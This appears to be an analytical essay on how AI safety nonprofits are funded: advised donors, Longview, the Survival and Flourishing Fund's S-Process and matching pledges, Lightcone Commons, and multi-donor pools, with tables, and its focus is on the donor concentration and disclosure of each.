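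Both descriptions can be true of the same grant. Suppose a Texas oilman funds a conservative think tank after finding it on Coefficient Giving's list. A Republican senator's aide who sees his name would be right to conclude that a conservative thought the work worth funding, but wrong to conclude that conservatives found the group without help from Good Ventures' advisers.

The think tank could correct her by adding "on the advice of Coefficient Giving" beside the oilman's name. If she still trusts its work, the benefit came from his support, but if she stops trusting it, part of the benefit came from her not knowing about the adviser. A group that would refuse to add those words for fear of losing her trust is concealing the adviser's role, even though the donor and his money are real.

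After his first grant, the oilman also shows independent judgment if he brings his own candidates to the staff, funds a group they rejected, or keeps supporting one after they lose interest. The high refusal rate suggests that at least some advised donors have firm views of their own, but it doesn't show how many of them consider groups that aren't on the list.

### How much money outside donors have given

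In 2024, Coefficient Giving directed more than $100 million across all causes from donors other than Good Ventures, about 15% of the funds it raised or directed that year. In 2025, the amount more than doubled, to over $200 million out of more than $1 billion, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026). The partnerships team grew from two people to ten over the year.

The outside share therefore rose from about 15% to roughly 20%. Open Philanthropy put its 2024 recommendations at $650 million, so Good Ventures' part was about $550 million, and in 2025 it was about $800 million. By these rough estimates, outside giving grew by about $100 million and Good Ventures' giving by about $250 million. The dollar gap between them widened, even though Coefficient Giving relied on Good Ventures for a smaller share of its funding.

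Much less of the outside money went to AI than to global health. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that outside donors had given more than $300 million over two years, mostly to global health causes. If the total was close to $300 million, less than about $150 million went to everything else, including AI, pandemics and farm animals. One reason is that Open Philanthropy's first big success with other donors was a fund to reduce lead poisoning, which had raised $104 million by early 2025, some of it from Good Ventures.

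The best figure for AI comes from the 2024 call for proposals, in which Open Philanthropy estimated that the 20 or so other donors it worked with would probably give more than $50 million to the field that year. Open Philanthropy can't take credit for all of that, because the total includes grants the donors found by themselves or through other advisers. It said it recommended "tens of millions of dollars" in grants through its custom advice in 2024, spread over dozens of donors and nearly all its causes.

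Some donors would also have made the same grants without advice. The critic who doubted Open Philanthropy's contacts on the right guessed that, excluding such grants, about 95% of the giving it influenced in 2024 still came from Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy's staff rejected that figure, particularly for AI governance, where the critic agreed that the share might be substantially lower. They disagreed partly because Open Philanthropy's 15% counts outside money that it raised or directed, while the critic wanted to count only money that donors gave because of its influence.

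The larger measure is more useful to a grantee worried about dependence, because a second donor's money pays salaries whether or not an adviser caused the gift. The critic's measure is better for judging the partnerships team, but nobody has published it for AI.

### Longview as a second adviser

Donors who want advice from a group other than Coefficient Giving can go to Longview Philanthropy, which designs a giving strategy for each client and moves most of its money through recommendations. Its threshold for tailored advice is $1 million, four times Coefficient Giving's.

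Manifund reports that Longview Philanthropy directed more than $60 million to AI safety in 2025, over twice its 2024 figure, and more than $75 million across all its work. Longview says in *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* that it entered 2026 with six AI grantmakers and that its support in 2025 included U.S. policy advocacy.

Longview once gave a target of $200 million for 2026 in its hiring materials, and said this would make it the second-largest funder in the field. It has since taken that page down. In a later job advert, it said only that 2026 would be "substantially bigger" than 2025, so the $200 million is best read as an old ambition. According to Manifund, Longview listed 37 staff by November 2026, ten of them in its AI programme.

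Coefficient Giving describes Longview as advising donors independently and says it is glad of the extra advisory capacity. But it has helped pay for that capacity. It says it gave Longview early general operating support, and the October 2024 grant of about $15.2 million also went to operating costs. Coefficient Giving also offers to connect its own donors with Longview's funds.

A funder that pays an adviser's salaries gets no vote on the adviser's recommendations, but the funding could make staff reluctant to tell a client that one of Coefficient Giving's favourite grantees is weak. Some EA Funds managers thought they should defer more to Open Philanthropy. Longview's staff have given no similar public account, and they may often disagree with Coefficient Giving. Outsiders can't easily tell, because advisers rarely publish the names of groups they advise clients against funding.

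### Forethought and the value of a second endorsement

Forethought, a nonprofit that researches how to handle the transition to superintelligent AI, appealed for donations around the end of 2025. It reported that two advisers, Longview and Coefficient Giving, had each evaluated and endorsed it and were pitching it to donors in their networks. Coefficient Giving had also recently checked with Good Ventures, which did not consider Forethought a good fit for its preferences at the time.

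Coefficient Giving kept recommending Forethought even though its largest client, Good Ventures, would not fund it, so its advice did not just copy Good Ventures' decisions. The advice was useful because any donor who followed it would bring Forethought money from a new source. Yet even with two endorsements, Forethought had not raised all the money it thought it might need. Its head explained that the work was unusual and that most of its likely donors did not give enough to fill the gap easily, but added that some of the information was new and existing donors might still give more.

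A new donor may reasonably feel safer with two endorsements than with one, but how much safer depends on whether the advisers could have made the same mistake. Suppose a quarter of the groups seeking money are strong, and each adviser endorses 80% of strong groups and 30% of weak ones. One endorsement raises the chance that a group is strong from 25% to 47%. A second, independent endorsement raises it to 70%. If the second adviser just follows the first, the chance stays at 47%.

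The endorsements of Forethought probably fall between these cases. Longview has its own grantmakers, but it has taken money from Coefficient Giving, and the two work in the same small field. Coefficient Giving's view of Forethought may be both unusually well informed and unusually friendly. In his letter, Berger regretted losing several long-serving staff who worked on big-picture AI strategy, and said Forethought and the research organisation METR could be excellent homes for such work.

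Longview and Coefficient Giving may agree about Forethought because it is good. To count their agreement as two independent judgements, a donor would want to know whether Longview reached its view before it learned Coefficient Giving's, and whether it spoke to different people. An example of a group that Coefficient Giving endorsed and Longview turned down would also help show that Longview judges independently.

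## Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund and shared grant rounds

A donor who relies on one adviser may never hear about the groups that adviser overlooks. To avoid this, Jaan Tallinn recruits about a dozen evaluators who don't have to agree with one another. His Survival and Flourishing Fund distributed about $2 million in its first grant round in 2019, according to the fund's *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. By 2025 the round had grown to nearly $35 million, all from Tallinn. In 2026 Moskovitz paid for almost half of a much larger round, and both men backed Lightcone Commons, a new platform that uses much the same method.

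### How the S-Process turns opinions into grants

Tallinn developed the method, called the S-Process, with the AI researcher Andrew Critch and Oliver Habryka of Lightcone Infrastructure. The S stands for simulation, because the software shows evaluators and funders how the grants would differ if they changed their minds.

Each evaluator draws a curve for each applicant, showing the value of each additional dollar. A think tank's first $200,000 might keep its only analyst employed, while the next $300,000 would pay for conferences. Suppose an evaluator scores the think tank's first $200,000 at 10 units of good per dollar and the next $300,000 at 4, and scores a small laboratory's first $400,000 at 6. If she has $500,000 to direct, the software gives $200,000 to the think tank and $300,000 to the laboratory. If she has $700,000, the laboratory gets its full $400,000 and the think tank gets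 another $100,000.

When there are several evaluators, the software has them take turns funding whichever remaining opportunity they score highest. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) explained that this generally favours grants that at least one evaluator is excited about over grants that all of them merely like. Suppose three evaluators have $300,000 each, and each scores a different favourite at 10, the other two favourites at zero, and the same laboratory at 6. If each favourite can use $300,000, the favourites get all the money and the laboratory gets none, although its average score is almost twice theirs.

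The Survival and Flourishing Fund partly corrects for this with a simulated evaluator, the Synthetic Mean Recommender, which uses the average of everyone's curves. In 2025, the fund recommended $1,607,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group. One panel of three evaluators accounted for $1,561,000 of that, and the simulated evaluator accounted for none. But the simulated evaluator accounted for $676,000 of the $919,000 recommended for FAR AI, another research group, which no panel had favoured as strongly.

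Funders also draw curves for the evaluators. Tallinn might let one evaluator direct the first $2 million and then spread his money among the others as her next picks become less promising. He can also adjust the final grants or ignore the software. In 2023 he gave $1 million to a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for which the S-Process recommended $223,000. *SFF's "S-process" for making grant recommendations* says that funders agree on the evaluators and always have the final say.

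The evaluators bring different views, but they have little time. Zvi Mowshowitz, an evaluator in 2024 and 2025, worked well beyond the required hours. He wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Zvi, 2025) that he still could not seriously investigate every promising application and had to rely heavily on rules of thumb. If the other evaluators do the same, they could all overlook a group whose value takes a week to understand.

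### Separate tracks and early grants

The fund divides its evaluators into three tracks. Six people sit on the Main Track. Three sit on the Freedom Track, whose members look for ways to prevent concentrations of authority, and three on the Fairness Track, whose members look for ways AI could empower people who have little power. All of them can evaluate any eligible application in the main round, and in 2025 they worked across tracks so often that the fund called the distinctions between tracks less meaningful.

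The panels still matter because the funders can trust some evaluators more than others. The 2026 figures below come from Manifund.

| Who directed the money | 2025 | 2026 | Estimate before the 2026 round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track, six evaluators | $14.97 million | $13.49 million | $10–20 million |
| Freedom Track, three evaluators | $13.99 million | $31.22 million | $2–4 million |
| Fairness Track, three evaluators | $1.80 million | $8.02 million | $2–4 million |
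| Simulated average evaluator | $3.58 million | $10.40 million | None given |
| Total | $34.33 million | $63.13 million | $14–28 million |

In 2026, three of the round's twelve evaluators directed about half the money. These three, on the Freedom Track, directed roughly $10.4 million each, compared with $2.2 million for each Main Track evaluator. The most likely reason is that one or both funders chose to defer to the Freedom Track evaluators.

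Most applicants also need approval from an earlier group of judges. A round takes six to eight months, so the fund makes faster "speculation grants" to groups that need money sooner. About 40 people, called Speculators, can approve these grants, each from a budget of roughly $400,000 to $500,000. Receiving one guarantees that the evaluators will consider the application. An evaluator can add an application that didn't receive one, but the fund says that more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had a speculation grant.

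The fund deducts the early grant from the amount the evaluators later recommend. If they recommend less than the early grant, the group keeps the full early grant. In 2025, for example, the evaluators recommended $383,000 for the Secure AI Project, which had already been awarded $520,000.

Forty Speculators are likely to notice more good groups than one grantmaker would. But Tallinn or an adviser to the fund chooses them, and they take his philanthropic priorities into account. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF's Speculation Grants Program*, Speculators' budgets rise or fall with the value the S-Process later assigns to their grants. Speculators who want larger budgets therefore have a reason to approve groups the evaluators will like. This discourages careless grants, but may also discourage grants to groups that only the Speculator understands.

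### Matching pledges

Since 2025, applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund have been able to ask for some of their money as a matching pledge, which they can claim only as they raise money elsewhere. The program's aims include a wider range of funders for the field and more independence for grantees, according to the fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*. In the program's first year, pledges made up about $9.7 million of the $34.33 million recommended, or 28%.

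An applicant chooses the matching rate, the deadline, the amount it hopes to raise and the amount it wants as an ordinary grant before matching begins. In the fund's example, a hypothetical Beta Institute asks for $35,000 as an ordinary grant and hopes to raise $50,000 from others, with the fund's donors giving $2 for every $1 raised. Its pledge can therefore be at most $100,000. If the total S-Process recommendation is $100,000, Beta gets $35,000 outright and a pledge of $65,000, and must raise $32,500 to claim the whole pledge. If the recommendation is only $20,000, Beta gets all of it outright.

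The fund's sample matching rates range from $4 to 25 cents for every $1 raised. Its donors supply 80% of the combined total at the highest rate and 20% at the lowest.

The fund encourages applicants to accept the harder terms by giving more weight to applications that do. It multiplies the evaluators' scores by the expected value of the pledge, including the outside gifts it attributes to the pledge, divided by the value of the same money without matching. Suppose every dollar is equally useful and Beta is sure to claim its $65,000. The recommendation would then be worth $132,500 instead of $100,000, so Beta's scores would rise by about a third. At a one-to-one rate, they would rise by 65%. The software also accounts for the chance that a group will not claim the full pledge.

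For some groups, nearly all the money still to be paid after the 2025 round depended on fundraising. MIRI's recommendation consisted of a $215,000 speculation grant and a $1,392,000 matching pledge. A pledge of that size gives a director a strong reason to look for new donors, but it also makes the group's income less certain, and fundraising takes time from other work.

A matching pledge doesn't necessarily bring in new money. Gifts that donors had already promised can count if the money arrives after the announcement, and donors don't need to know about the match. A group with a loyal donor could therefore collect the whole pledge without finding anyone new, although it can choose to exclude that donor. The benefit is clearest when a group excludes the loyal donor and has to find another.

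The program's most important restriction is that money given directly or indirectly by a round's own funders does not qualify for a match. In 2025 Tallinn was the only funder, so a grant from Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation, could count as an outside donation. In 2026 Moskovitz was also a funder, so under the same rule such a grant could not count. A grantee with a 2026 pledge would have to find donors other than the field's two best-known ones, which serves the program's aims better than letting one match the other.

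Tallinn also uses matching outside the grant rounds. He has promised at least $5 million towards a prize for starting inspections between leading AI companies, plus $1 for every $2 from other funders, up to another $5 million. The fund also publishes recommendations that Tallinn's money didn't cover, such as those in *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). If other donors follow these recommendations, the money comes from more sources, but the same evaluators still choose who receives it.

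### Moskovitz joins the 2026 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund ran rounds with more than one funder before 2026, although Manifund calls the 2026 main round its first. The fund's *SFF-2020-H1 S-process recommendations announcement* lists Tallinn, Jed McCaleb (a cryptocurrency entrepreneur) and the fund itself as funders. In the second half of 2023, the fund ran a round for Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. The institute's listed grants came to about $1.5 million, or 17% of the round's $9.16 million in recommendations. Tallinn was the only funder in 2024, according to the *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), and again in 2025.

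The second funder's contribution in 2026 was still unusually large. Moskovitz contributed $29.03 million, 46% of the total, and Tallinn contributed the other $34.10 million. These figures are from mid-October, after the fund had revised its total down by about $1.4 million, and it warned that details could change again.

Applicants had little reason to expect this, because the fund's application page named Tallinn as the round's only funder. Liron Shapira (2026), a podcaster and one of the evaluators, also presented the fund as Tallinn's in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* A director who applied because she wanted a funder other than Moskovitz could have received some of his money.

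The case for welcoming Moskovitz's money is that people outside his usual advisers helped decide where it went. Shapira was already an evaluator before the April deadline, as was the blogger Scott Alexander, who announced it in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 428*. Moskovitz therefore probably inherited much of a panel recruited for Tallinn. If those evaluators backed a group that Coefficient Giving had rejected, the group could now receive Moskovitz's money.

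How much this spreads the choice of grantees depends on Moskovitz. Under the fund's usual rules, he could decide how far to trust each evaluator and make final adjustments. If he assigned most of his money to evaluators who already shared Coefficient Giving's views, little would change. Large grants from him to groups that Coefficient Giving had declined would be the best evidence of wider selection. Even then, the effect on the field would be modest, because $29 million is about 3% of what Manifund expects Coefficient Giving to spend on AI safety in 2026.

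The argument against shared rounds is that a grant from the fund no longer counts as independent of Moskovitz, as Larkspur's apparently even split illustrated. Tallinn supplied all the money in the 2025 round but only 54% in 2026.

However, Tallinn gave $34.10 million in 2026, close to the $34.33 million recommended in 2025, so all of the growth came from Moskovitz. The amount of money from other sources hardly changed, even though its share of the round nearly halved. That makes the arrangement better for the field than the percentage suggests, unless Tallinn would have given more without a partner. The objection will become much stronger if he gives less in later rounds because Moskovitz can make up the difference.

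Moskovitz's share of any one grant could also be far from the round's average. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute supplied 17% of the money overall, but $365,000 of the $376,000 recommended for the Future Society, a policy group, and none of the $548,000 for SecureBio, which works on pandemic risks. The fund published each funder's amount for each grantee that year, so outsiders could see the difference.

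Replacing Moskovitz's money with Tallinn's won't help a group that wants donors without ties to AI companies because, according to Shapira, Tallinn is one of Anthropic's largest shareholders.

### Grants that the organisers did not carry out

In 2026, Survival and Flourishing Corp (SFC), the company that helps to run the rounds, did not facilitate some grants that had both an evaluator's recommendation and a willing funder. SFC's chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, acknowledged this in a September update that Manifund quotes, writing that the process had "created confusion and uncertainty, backlash from some Evaluators" and delays.

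SFC said it did not want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame and coarsen the public debate about AI. The second standard leaves more room for judgement, because one evaluator may find a blunt campaign inflammatory while another considers it necessary.

That judgement matters because the S-Process exists to let one enthusiastic evaluator fund something that others dislike. If the organisers apply a common standard to everyone's choices, they can reintroduce the shared error that separate evaluators were meant to reduce. But the organisers handle the grants and may have to answer for them, so they have a legitimate interest in what they help fund. Caleb Parikh described similar pressure at the Long-Term Future Fund.

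SFC also invited nine outside organisations to give a positive or negative opinion, or abstain, on 30 to 35 grants whose benefits and harms were disputed. SFC says that these organisations had no power to decide and that it had wrongly described them in earlier messages as able to approve or veto grants. Three of the four organisations it has named, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation, received grant recommendations in the 2025 round. They know the field well, but they may also compete for money with the groups they reviewed.

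In October, after the results came out, the fund withdrew its recommendation to fund the researcher John Wentworth, citing public statements that it said were contrary to its values. He had already received a speculation grant.

### Splitting the bill on Lightcone Commons

Habryka, who had complained in 2024 that Open Philanthropy discouraged his work for other funders, announced Lightcone Commons in July 2026. Moskovitz was among its first backers. The platform brings together funders, applicants and evaluators. Each funder can follow the evaluators they trust or pick projects themselves. Lightcone Commons says funders can join or leave at any time without committing money in advance.

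Habryka thinks wealthy people often give badly because they struggle to find someone they can trust with a fortune. In *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, he said many end up relying on somebody they already know very well. On Lightcone Commons, a newcomer can read the evaluators' arguments with one another and give each only part of the budget.

No funder or evaluator can block another's grant. The platform's staff may refuse to process a grant, but the funder can then pay the grantee directly.

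When two funders want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets until one of them wants to stop. Suppose one funder has $10 million and the other $5 million. The first wants a project to receive up to $100,000, and the second up to $150,000.

| Part of the grant | Funder with $10 million | Funder with $5 million |
|---|---|---|
| First $100,000, which both want to fund | $66,667 | $33,333 |
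| Next $50,000, which only the second wants to fund | $0 | $50,000 |
| Total | $66,667 | $83,333 |

The second funder pays more despite having half the money, because she wants the project to grow further. Each funder pays less than it would have cost to reach the same target alone, and can spend the savings on the next project on their list.

The first funder could try to free-ride by pretending not to want the project. The second would then pay the full $150,000, and the first would have another $66,667 for something else. Zvi (2026), an evaluator on the platform, said in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that people can game the system somewhat, but not without making it obvious. Funders' orders of priority are normally visible to other participants, and all the funders must approve their final grants before a round closes. That should deter crude attempts, but nobody can easily prove that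 a funder privately likes a project more than he claims.

Tallinn pledged $10 million to the first round on condition that other funders gave $10 million. Moskovitz planned to give about $5 million to that round, and $10 million over the first year if it went well. The other pledges on the tentative list at launch totaled at least $9.3 million, including roughly $2 million from the Long-Term Future Fund, which was about to close. Without Moskovitz, the listed minimums would have fallen just short of Tallinn's condition. His money could therefore help release Tallinn's, which a Good Ventures grant could not do under the matching rules for a round that both men fund.

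Based on those early figures, a project that every funder wanted would have received about 41% of its grant from Tallinn and 21% from Moskovitz, giving it several backers and no majority donor. But by 1 November the platform expected to distribute about $45 million, well above the planned $15 million to $25 million, and its site listed amounts for only two of the funders. The early percentages are therefore a poor guide to the final ones. Later that month the platform announced that it had decided the grants.

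Fewer people may be choosing projects than the list of funders suggests. Alexander and Mowshowitz both evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2026 and were among the fifteen evaluators on Lightcone Commons. Habryka, whose organisation runs the platform, is an evaluator too. An applicant rejected in one round may therefore face some of the same judges in the other.

The platform also pays its evaluators a standard fee of 2% of the money they direct. At that rate, an evaluator whom Moskovitz trusted with $5 million would earn $100,000, although the platform lowers its fees for large funders. She would not be his employee but would have a reason to keep his trust. Moskovitz could also bring in his own evaluators, including Coefficient Giving's staff. His money would then go through a shared round, but the people who already advise him would still choose the grants.

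## Pooled funds with many donors

Donors to a pooled fund give its managers control over the budget and final grants, whereas funders on Lightcone Commons keep that control themselves. If a think tank gets $200,000 from a pooled fund, its funders' page will look the same whether the money came from a thousand donors or nearly all of it came from one person.

### From the donor to the funders' page

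Suppose a retired engineer gives $500 to a pooled fund and a businesswoman gives $500,000. Both gifts usually go to a charity that serves as the fund's legal host. The host owns the money once it accepts the gifts, and it legally makes any grants. The fund's manager, who may work for a different organisation, investigates possible grantees and recommends which ones the host should fund. The hypothetical Larkspur Institute then receives $200,000 and lists the fund on its website.

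The businesswoman can drop out of public view as soon as the host accepts her gift. The host knows her name and may tell the manager, but neither has to tell Larkspur. If neither does, Larkspur can name only the fund, even if it honestly tries to name every funder.

Longview Philanthropy's public pool, the Emerging Challenges Fund, had a separate host of this kind. Donors could give through the website of Giving What We Can, a charity that encourages people to donate more and donate well. These were legally donations to Giving What We Can, according to the fund's old donor page, a copy of which is on the grants directory Granted AI. Longview's staff recommended the grants.

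Money can pass through further intermediaries. Giving What We Can's Risks and Resilience Fund has given to the Emerging Challenges Fund, so some donors' money passed through two pools before reaching a grantee. A grantee's money can also go to a charity that hosts its project. Tax data on Siviq show that Longview's American arm gave the Players Philanthropy Fund, a Maryland charity that hosts other people's projects, $51,000 for work on European AI governance. The entry gives the work's purpose but doesn't name the project.

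A pool with many donors can still depend heavily on one of them. Suppose two funds each raise $10 million. The first gets $6 million from one donor and $4,000 from each of a thousand others. The second gets $2 million from each of five donors. The first fund has about 200 times as many donors, but it would lose 60% of its income if its largest donor left, while the second would lose 20%.

### The Emerging Challenges Fund

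Longview Philanthropy opened the fund in August 2022 under the name Longtermism Fund so that anyone could support work on extreme risks from AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons. In addition to applying its usual criteria, Longview preferred projects that would benefit from having many donors and whose case a range of donors could follow.

The fund's 2024 grants show why the number of donors might matter. Of the roughly $1.29 million the fund granted that year, more than half ($733,000) went to six civil society organisations that had been invited to help draft the code of practice for the EU's AI Act. Longview argued that such organisations needed varied sources of money to remain credibly independent of any single interest group.

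The pool gave the six groups money from many donors, but Longview's grantmakers chose all six, and Open Philanthropy had helped to pay Longview's operating costs. An official in Brussels would have had good reason to find the fund reassuring if they worried that one wealthy donor was buying influence over the code, but not if they worried that a single set of advisers decided which groups could afford to take part.

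Longview also published the reasons for its choices. In its August 2023 report, the Longtermism Fund (2023) explained why it recommended $220,000 for ARC Evals (now METR), which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. Small donors could read the reasons and stop giving if they disagreed.

The fund grew but stayed small. Its listed grants for 2023 total about $732,000. Longview Philanthropy reports that 2,171 donors contributed $1.5 million in 2025, or about $690 each. The true average may be higher, because Longview later gave the fund's lifetime total as "more than 2,000" donors, which suggests that 2,171 could also be a lifetime count.

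Longview had directed more than $50 million by the time it published those figures in November 2025, and later put its total for the year at more than $75 million. The public fund therefore supplied about 2% of the money Longview moved. Its 2,171 donors together gave about as much as fifteen people giving $100,000 each, the threshold for Longview's private funds.

Longview Philanthropy was still inviting new donors to its *Emerging Challenges Fund* on 19 November 2025, according to a dated copy of its appeal, but it has since closed the fund. On the fund's page, Longview says that the fund granted more than $3.5 million over its life, and that donations already in progress would join a final grant round if Giving What We Can received them by 30 September 2026. Longview explained that a public fund covering several causes takes sustained time and attention to run well, and that its own comparative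 advantage is advising major donors.

The figures support that explanation. Donations were rising when Longview decided to close the fund, so a collapse in interest probably wasn't the cause. But four years of work on the fund had produced less than $1 million a year in grants, and one new client of Longview's advisory service could give as much. An organisation that wants to move the most money per hour of staff time will advise clients instead of running the fund.

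The closure still means that groups like the six in Europe lose the claim that thousands of ordinary people support their work, which a few more large donors can't replace. Longview now points small donors to the Risks and Resilience Fund, which covers the same risks, though Longview says it has not evaluated that fund in depth.

### Longview's private Frontier AI Fund

Longview's private Frontier AI Fund is much larger. In June 2026, Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund* page reported that the fund had raised $20 million between December 2024 and September 2025 and paid out $11.1 million to 18 organisations. In those nine months, it granted about three times as much as the Emerging Challenges Fund did in four years.

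By August, Longview Philanthropy had removed both dollar figures and kept only the number of organisations. It offers the fund's first grant report to people considering a gift of more than $100,000. The public page lists the grantees' areas of work (research, engineering, field-building, communications and advocacy) but not their names.

It also doesn't say how many donors the fund has. If each gave at least $100,000, the $20 million came from at most 200 donors, and possibly from only one. Some donors may have come through Coefficient Giving, which offers to introduce its donors to Longview's funds.

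### Two pools that courted new donors

JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at the investment firm BlackRock, started the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund in September 2023 to act quickly when a gap opens. The fund takes no open applications and has about one full-time staff member, so Zhang largely decides who gets the money.

The fund has grown fast. The profile *JueYan Zhang* on the website of Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that Eric and Wendy Schmidt finance, once put the amount raised at more than $10 million. The fund's own description in Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund* now puts it at more than $30 million, with over 150 grants. That page publicly lists 46 projects, which received $4.6 million. Manifund estimates that the fund has given away $47 million, but its database itemises only 9% of that.

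Little is publicly known about the donors. Draft notes by Manifold (2025), marked as very out of date, describe them as individuals who give between $100,000 and $10 million a year. With a range that wide, the fund could consist of dozens of similar gifts, or one person could supply most of it.

Zhang's independence from Coefficient Giving is valuable to groups that Coefficient Giving has turned down. But he is also one of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Speculators and sits on the advisory board of Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme. If a group fails to impress him, he may have a say in its other applications too.

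According to Manifund, the Astralis Foundation makes the stronger public claim that no single donor dominates its funding, which it pools from "well over a dozen donors across several countries". Astralis is a British not-for-profit with a sister foundation in Sweden, and it focuses on AI safety and governance in Europe and Asia. It refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, from governments, and from political parties active in AI policy.

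Astralis Foundation began with a more prominent backer. In 2024, Escape the City's recruitment page *Astralis Foundation* described it as "spearheaded by a major European philanthropist" and gave its expected first-year funds as $15 million to $45 million. Astralis's later job notice *AI Governance Fund Lead* reported more than $20 million from 15 donors. Astralis may well have used one person's commitment to attract the other donors, which is how a new pool should grow.

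But outsiders can't tell how far that process has gone, because "dominates" isn't defined numerically. If 15 donors split $20 million equally, each would supply less than 7%. If one gave $8 million, that donor would supply 40% of the pool, short of a majority, and the other 14 would average about $860,000. The donors' shares may also have changed since then. Astralis said in August 2026 that it had mobilised more than $60 million that year, twice what it had raised in its first 18 months. A few very large gifts could have produced that growth.

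Its refusal of industry money is easier to judge, because anyone who identifies a donor can check where that person works. The refusal also makes Astralis useful to groups that want funders without ties to AI companies. But Manifund's summary of the rule doesn't mention shareholders, so it is unclear whether Astralis would accept a gift from a large Anthropic shareholder such as Jaan Tallinn.

### Pools that AI companies pay into

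Other pools reduce reliance on Moskovitz and Tuna by taking money from AI companies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, set up its AI Safety Fund in late 2023 with more than $10 million. The forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists those four companies as donors, along with Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. It doesn't list how much each gave.

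At first the Meridian Institute, a separate nonprofit, managed the fund. In June 2025 Meridian announced it was closing, and the Forum took over. The donors stayed the same, but the companies' own association now managed money for research on the companies' products. In December 2025 the Forum announced 11 grants totaling more than $5 million, including one to Apollo Research for monitors that catch AI agents scheming. The Forum said the winners came from over 100 proposals after a rigorous review, but didn't name the reviewers. Since the calls for proposals went out in 2024, Meridian may have done much of the selection before the Forum took over.

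The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, runs a larger pool called the Alignment Project, which pays for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. It opened in July 2025 with £15 million. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* compared that with the roughly $12 million Open Philanthropy had spent on similar technical research in 2024. The article disclosed that Open Philanthropy was Transformer's main funder. By February 2026 the pool had grown to more than £27 million (about $36 million).

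The Institute lists 16 backers, including itself, other government bodies, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business and several philanthropic funds. Only OpenAI's contribution is public. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* put it at £5.6 million, about 21% of the money. The largest backer's share is therefore at least 21%, and could be much higher if the British government paid for most of the rest.

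Counting the names on the list also overstates the number of independent sources. One backer is the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, whose own donors aren't visible. Another is Renaissance Philanthropy, which helps administer OpenAI's grant, according to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. Unless Renaissance added money of its own, OpenAI's gift accounts for two of the 16 names.

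The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Staff shortlisted 101, and expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. The Institute then funded 60 projects and published the list.

*The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed each funder to review and score applications by its own criteria before the final decisions. OpenAI, which joined later, said that its money did not influence the selection process and only paid for more projects that had already passed review. No similar public statement covers Anthropic or Amazon, which were backers from the start. It is not known whether either company scored applications.

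Because others can check the results of this pool's grantees, company money is less of a problem here than it would be for a pool that funds policy work. A think tank that advises on how to regulate OpenAI would gain little independence by replacing Good Ventures' money with OpenAI's.

The Alignment Project may not be a lasting source, either. The UK AI Security Institute had planned to open a second round in summer 2026, but its page *The Alignment Project* now says that a similar programme is unlikely that year.

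### What the six funds disclose

| Fund | Donors | Largest donor's share | Who selects | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging Challenges Fund | More than 2,000 | Not in its public summaries | Longview's grantmakers | Totals, grants and reasons |
| Frontier AI Fund | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Longview's grantmakers | Number and type of grantees |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | JueYan Zhang | Running totals and a minority of grants |
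| Astralis Foundation | "Well over a dozen" | Undisclosed, but Astralis says none dominates | Astralis's staff | Some grantees, and totals in job notices |
| AI Safety Fund | At least eight | Undisclosed | Unnamed reviewers | Main donors, grantees and total, but not each donor's gift |
| Alignment Project | 16 listed backers | Undisclosed, but at least 21% | Expert reviewers and a moderation board; backers may score | Backers, grantees and OpenAI's gift |

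The largest donor's share would show whether a pool really reduces dependence, but that figure is missing for all six funds. All of them except Longview's private fund are more open about their grants than about their donors.

Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Schmidt Sciences paid into both the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project, so a laboratory with grants from both has less varied support than its list of funders suggests.

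### Privacy and the transparency objection

Managers have reasons to keep some information private. Longview Philanthropy says that sending reports only to donors lets its private funds support "higher-variance, ambitious, or confidential projects". A group might be arranging talks between officials who would withdraw if the talks became public, or recruiting a founder who has not yet told her employer. A manager who must defend each grant in public may also avoid good projects that sound strange. When the Emerging Challenges Fund tested grants for legibility, it was partly considering how they would look.

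Donors have their own reasons to stay anonymous. Someone known to give millions to AI safety can expect a stream of requests and, if the subject becomes partisan, attacks on their business or family. Moskovitz's story about the San Francisco district attorney shows how a donor can be blamed for a grantee's later choices. Anonymity also helps spread the field's funding across more donors when someone would give $2 million anonymously but nothing under their own name. Lightcone Commons' first list of funders included two anonymous donors who together pledged at least $5 million, though the platform's site no longer mentions them.

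The objection is that privacy prevents outsiders from checking the pool's main selling point. A fund with 20 equal donors and a fund with one huge donor and 19 small ones can both be called "multi-donor". If the huge donor were Moskovitz, grantees could think they had diversified their funding when they had only added an intermediary. There is no evidence that this has happened at the Frontier AI Fund, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund or Astralis, but the information they publish isn't enough to rule it out.

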